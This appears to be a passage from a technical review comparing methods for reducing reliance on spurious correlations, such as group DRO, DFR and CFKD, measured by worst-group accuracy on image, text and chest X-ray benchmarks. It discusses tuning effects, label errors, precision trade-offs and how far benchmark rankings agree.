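| LISA | 80.6% | 67.7% | 67.0% | 75.6% | 37.4% | 37.4% |

On the four benchmarks, the best method beats ERM by 15.0 points when all group labels are available, 11.5 when only the validation set has them, and 8.6 when there are none. Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure, the two methods that rely on a first model's errors, do worse than ERM when there are no group labels for tuning.

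The columns for all group labels are somewhat too high, because those models were chosen by their WGA on the test set to find each method's best possible result. ERM shows the effect of this choice because it never trains on group labels. Its WGA on CheXpert is 50.2% when the model is chosen on the test set and 41.7% when it is chosen on validation data.

Without group labels, DFR balances the validation set by class. In Waterbirds this also balances the groups, which inflates DFR's lead over ERM. Excluding Waterbirds reduces that lead from 8.6 to 4.9 points, and classifier retraining then does slightly better than DFR.

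The paper's averages over all 12 datasets are unreliable because its summary figures for three datasets do not match its detailed results. On MIMICNotes, where the task is to predict death from clinical notes, ERM's WGA is 24.2% in the detailed results but 80.4% in the summary. For Living17, the summary lists average accuracy instead of WGA.

Adding rows from other papers would make the table misleading. On Waterbirds, ERM scores 69.1% in *Change is Hard* and 80.1% in the benchmark of Joshi and colleagues. Group DRO beats ERM in both studies, but a table that paired its 78.6% from *Change is Hard* with Joshi and colleagues' ERM score would rank ERM higher.

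Tuning probably explains part of the difference. *Change is Hard* tunes the learning rate, the batch size and group DRO's step size, but not weight decay, on which group DRO depends heavily. Pretraining matters too. With one vision transformer, ERM's WGA on Waterbirds was 82.7% after pretraining on 3.6 billion Instagram images and 39.6% after pretraining on 2.3 billion image–text pairs. This 43.1-point gap is larger than any method's gain in the table.

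### What higher worst-group accuracy costs

*Change is Hard* found that models with higher WGA tend to have lower precision on their worst class, and calls this a fundamental trade-off. The detailed results suggest that the trade-off depends on the dataset. Each cell below gives the ERM score, then the group DRO score, with all group labels available. Precision is for the class where it is lowest.

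| Dataset | WGA | Average accuracy | Lowest precision | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% → 78.6% | 84.1% → 88.8% | 60.7% → 70.9% | 12.9 → 9.1 |
| CelebA | 62.6% → 89.0% | 95.1% → 91.4% | 76.4% → 61.5% | 3.3 → 8.0 |
| CivilComments | 63.7% → 70.6% | 85.4% → 81.8% | 57.8% → 49.6% | 8.1 → 12.2 |
| MultiNLI | 66.8% → 76.0% | 80.9% → 81.1% | 76.0% → 74.7% | 8.1 → 9.8 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 68.9% → 74.4% | 78.2% → 76.9% | 71.1% → 68.7% | 3.4 → 4.7 |
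| CheXpert | 50.2% → 74.5% | 86.9% → 78.9% | 37.6% → 28.3% | 8.6 → 21.1 |
| MIMICNotes | 18.7% → 72.6% | 91.1% → 76.1% | 63.1% → 25.7% | 2.1 → 22.2 |

The largest costs occur where one class is rare. Suppose the rare class makes up a share $\pi$ of the data, and the model is right on a share $r$ of the rare class and $s$ of the common one. Then

$$\text{precision on the rare class} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)(1-s)}$$

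In CheXpert, $\pi$ is about 0.10, so a model that classifies 79% of each class correctly has a precision of about 29%, close to the measured value. ERM rarely predicts the rare class, so it makes fewer false alarms but does poorly on the groups within that class. On MIMICNotes, group DRO finds far more of the patients who die, but about three quarters of its predictions of death are wrong. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much trouble a false alarm causes the hospital.

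On Waterbirds, group DRO improved all four measures. Many of ERM's false positives are landbirds on water, so relying less on the background improves both accuracy on that group and precision on waterbirds. When WGA rises but precision falls, the model may mainly be predicting the rare class more often. Reporting precision alongside WGA helps distinguish the two cases.

### More groups and more classes

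Joshi and colleagues tried 16 random settings for each method, retrained the best three with three seeds each, and reported the best average, which makes all the scores slightly too high. They introduced the datasets SpuCoSun, which has 16 groups, and SpuCoAnimals, which contains landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs, each mostly on its usual background. Progressive data expansion (PDE) starts training on a group-balanced subset and gradually adds the remaining data.

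| Method | Group labels used for training | Waterbirds (2 classes, 4 groups) | CelebA (2 classes, 4 groups) | UrbanCars (2 classes, 8 groups) | SpuCoAnimals (4 classes, 8 groups) | Average with SpuCoSun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 80.1% | 78.7% | 56.8% | 39.0% | 56.8% |
| Just Train Twice | None | 83.1% | 81.5% | 68.3% | 57.4% | 69.2% |
| EIIL | None | 83.5% | 78.9% | 78.9% | 64.9% | 74.4% |
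| Spare | None | 91.6% | 86.5% | 80.5% | 61.6% | 76.5% |
| SSA | Validation set | 85.1% | 89.4% | 78.7% | 64.4% | 77.3% |
| Group DRO | Training set | 85.7% | 89.4% | 78.9% | 67.1% | 77.3% |
| DFR | Validation set | 90.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 66.5% | 79.1% |
| Group balancing | Training set | 88.1% | 88.6% | 82.7% | 69.9% | 79.8% |
| PDE | Training set | 90.3% | 91.0% | 84.3% | 70.1% | 80.7% |

Methods given more group labels mostly rank higher. In Joshi and colleagues' comparison, group balancing beats group DRO by 2.4 to 4.4 points on four datasets but trails it by 0.8 points on CelebA, although they write that group balancing wins on every dataset.

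Spare does best of the methods that train without group labels, but the test is not independent, because Yu Yang and Baharan Mirzasoleiman co-wrote both the benchmark paper and the paper that introduced Spare. Spare scores 80.5% on UrbanCars here, while Alavi got at most 32.3% with a re-implementation. Tuning probably explains part of the gap between the two Spare results, since the ERM baselines also differ widely (56.8% here and 20.0% in Alavi's tests).

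WGA falls further below average accuracy as the number of groups grows. Averaged over the eight methods, the gap is 6.9 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA, about 13 on the two datasets with eight groups, and 15.1 on SpuCoSun. Joshi and colleagues say the gap widens because it is harder to find hyperparameters that suit many weak groups at once. They also found that group DRO gave very different weights to minority groups of the same size, which may lead it to overfit one of them.

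Some of the increase comes from taking the minimum over a larger number of noisy scores. SpuCoSun has about 250 test images per group. If all 16 groups had a true accuracy of 79%, the lowest measured accuracy would be about 74.5% on average. The datasets also differ in difficulty and in the strength of the shortcut. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that a controlled experiment is impossible here, because changing the number of groups or classes changes other properties of the data.

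The evidence that the number of classes matters is weaker. The paper reports that with four classes, methods with higher worst-group accuracy have much lower average accuracy, whereas with two classes the two measures are almost unrelated. But on SpuCoAnimals, which has four classes, the correlation between the two measures across the eight methods is only −0.37. That negative correlation is due to a single method, Just Train Twice, without which it becomes +0.52.

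### Scarce data and very strong correlations

The official validation sets of Waterbirds, UrbanCars and the SpuCo datasets contain plenty of minority examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* removes this advantage. Its training and validation sets are both small, and the spurious correlation is extremely strong in both. It compares group DRO and DFR with three methods that build on explanations of a model's predictions:

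- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's representation that corresponds to the spurious attribute and removes it.
- RR-ClArC trains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to that direction.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) changes an image just enough to flip the model's prediction, and adds such images to the training data to break the correlation.

The explanation-based methods generally did better than group DRO and DFR, and CFKD improved generalization most consistently. CFKD is the only one of the five methods that needs no group labels, although it still requires a way to decide whether each edited image keeps its label. The ranking calls for caution because Sidney Bender, one of the study's two authors, also led the work that introduced CFKD. The study also applied group DRO to a model that had already learned the shortcut, whereas projects normally use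 it from the start of training.

Each method that needs group labels ran once with the true labels and once with labels from spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). SpRAy computes a heatmap for each image showing which regions influenced the model's prediction, then clusters the heatmaps so that a person can label a whole cluster at once instead of every image. This worked poorly when the features were complex or the minority groups were very small, which is when a project most needs help finding those groups. Tuning was also unreliable with so few minority examples, and the study describes this as a serious obstacle to using the methods in safety-critical work.

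### Whether the benchmarks measure reliance on a shortcut

Wrong labels limit what Waterbirds can measure. Jo and colleagues identified three landbird species that the dataset labels as waterbirds. The dataset has 11,788 images of 200 species, or about 59 per species, so roughly 177 of its 2,663 "waterbirds" are probably landbirds. A classifier that identified every bird correctly would score only about 93% on the waterbird groups, and the best published results are close to that. Because the errors affect whole species, a network can learn the wrong labels and score above 93%, so small differences near that level may not reflect better recognition of birds.

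In CelebA, group imbalance is mixed with class imbalance. Balanced softmax, a method in *Change is Hard*, corrects a model's scores for class size and uses no group labels in training. With group labels for tuning only, it raised WGA on CelebA from 57.6% to 83.3%, not far below group DRO's 89.0% with all group labels. On Waterbirds, it reached 74.1%, compared with 69.1% for ERM and 86.9% for weighting the loss by group. A large gain on CelebA is therefore weak evidence that a method removes shortcuts, unless the method also beats a simple correction for class size.

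Bell and colleagues found in 2024 that the best methods on one benchmark did poorly on another. The detailed results in *Change is Hard* show the same disagreement. With all group labels, DFR ranks first of 19 methods on Waterbirds and CelebA but joint 13th on MultiNLI, where group DRO is first. Rank correlations between benchmarks, calculated from these results, range from weak to strong:

| Pair of datasets | Rank correlation of WGA over 19 methods |
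|---|---|
| Waterbirds and MultiNLI | 0.35 |
| CelebA and MultiNLI | 0.39 |
| Waterbirds and CheXpert | 0.54 |
| Waterbirds and CelebA | 0.59 |
| CelebA and CheXpert | 0.80 |

Results on CelebA correlate best with results on CheXpert, which has a large class imbalance and almost no link between attribute and label. This again suggests that methods do well on CelebA largely by handling class imbalance. The correlations are rough because several of the 19 methods are close variants of one another.

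Results on MultiNLI differ from those on the other benchmarks, which fits Bell and colleagues' finding that MultiNLI's negation words are probably not the main reason for its low WGA. Averaging ranks across benchmarks hides these differences. For a given project, results on the benchmark most like its own data in class balance and shortcut strength are more informative than average ranks.

### Evidence from medical data

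*Change is Hard* also tests methods on naturally occurring groups in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, two collections of hospital chest X-rays. The task is to tell whether an X-ray shows any abnormality, and the groups combine this label with the patient's race and gender. On CheXpert, several methods raised WGA by more than 30 points without group labels, and group labels added almost nothing. On MIMIC-CXR, where the classes are more even, only methods with group labels on the training data made a clear difference, and the largest gain was 5.5 points.

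These gains for patient groups are real, but we can learn little about shortcuts from them, because race and gender are almost unrelated to the label in both collections. They fit Piratla and colleagues' earlier finding that group DRO helped little when the groups were hospitals, countries or regions.

CXRMultisite, the medical dataset with a clear shortcut, is partly artificial because its two source collections were sampled so that 90% of pneumonia patients come from MIMIC-CXR and 90% of healthy patients from CheXpert. Only about 1.7% of the test patients have pneumonia. ERM was 98.3% accurate with a WGA of 0%, but its accuracy averaged over the two classes was 50%, so it almost never predicted pneumonia. Its scores still separated the classes well, with a random pneumonia patient getting a higher pneumonia score than a random healthy patient about 93% of the time, the same as for a model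 trained with class weights. ERM had therefore probably learned the shortcut too, but pneumonia is so rare that ERM's scores were seldom high enough for it to predict the disease.

With class weights, the model did predict pneumonia, and its reliance on the hospital became visible. A rule that predicts pneumonia for all MIMIC-CXR images and no others would be right for 90% of each class, but its accuracy would average 50% over the four groups. Loss weighting by class scored almost the same, at 90.3% and 50.5%, with a WGA of 0.3%. Group labels for all 338,134 training images helped only a little, with the best method reaching a WGA of 27.8% and a spread of 11.4 points between runs.
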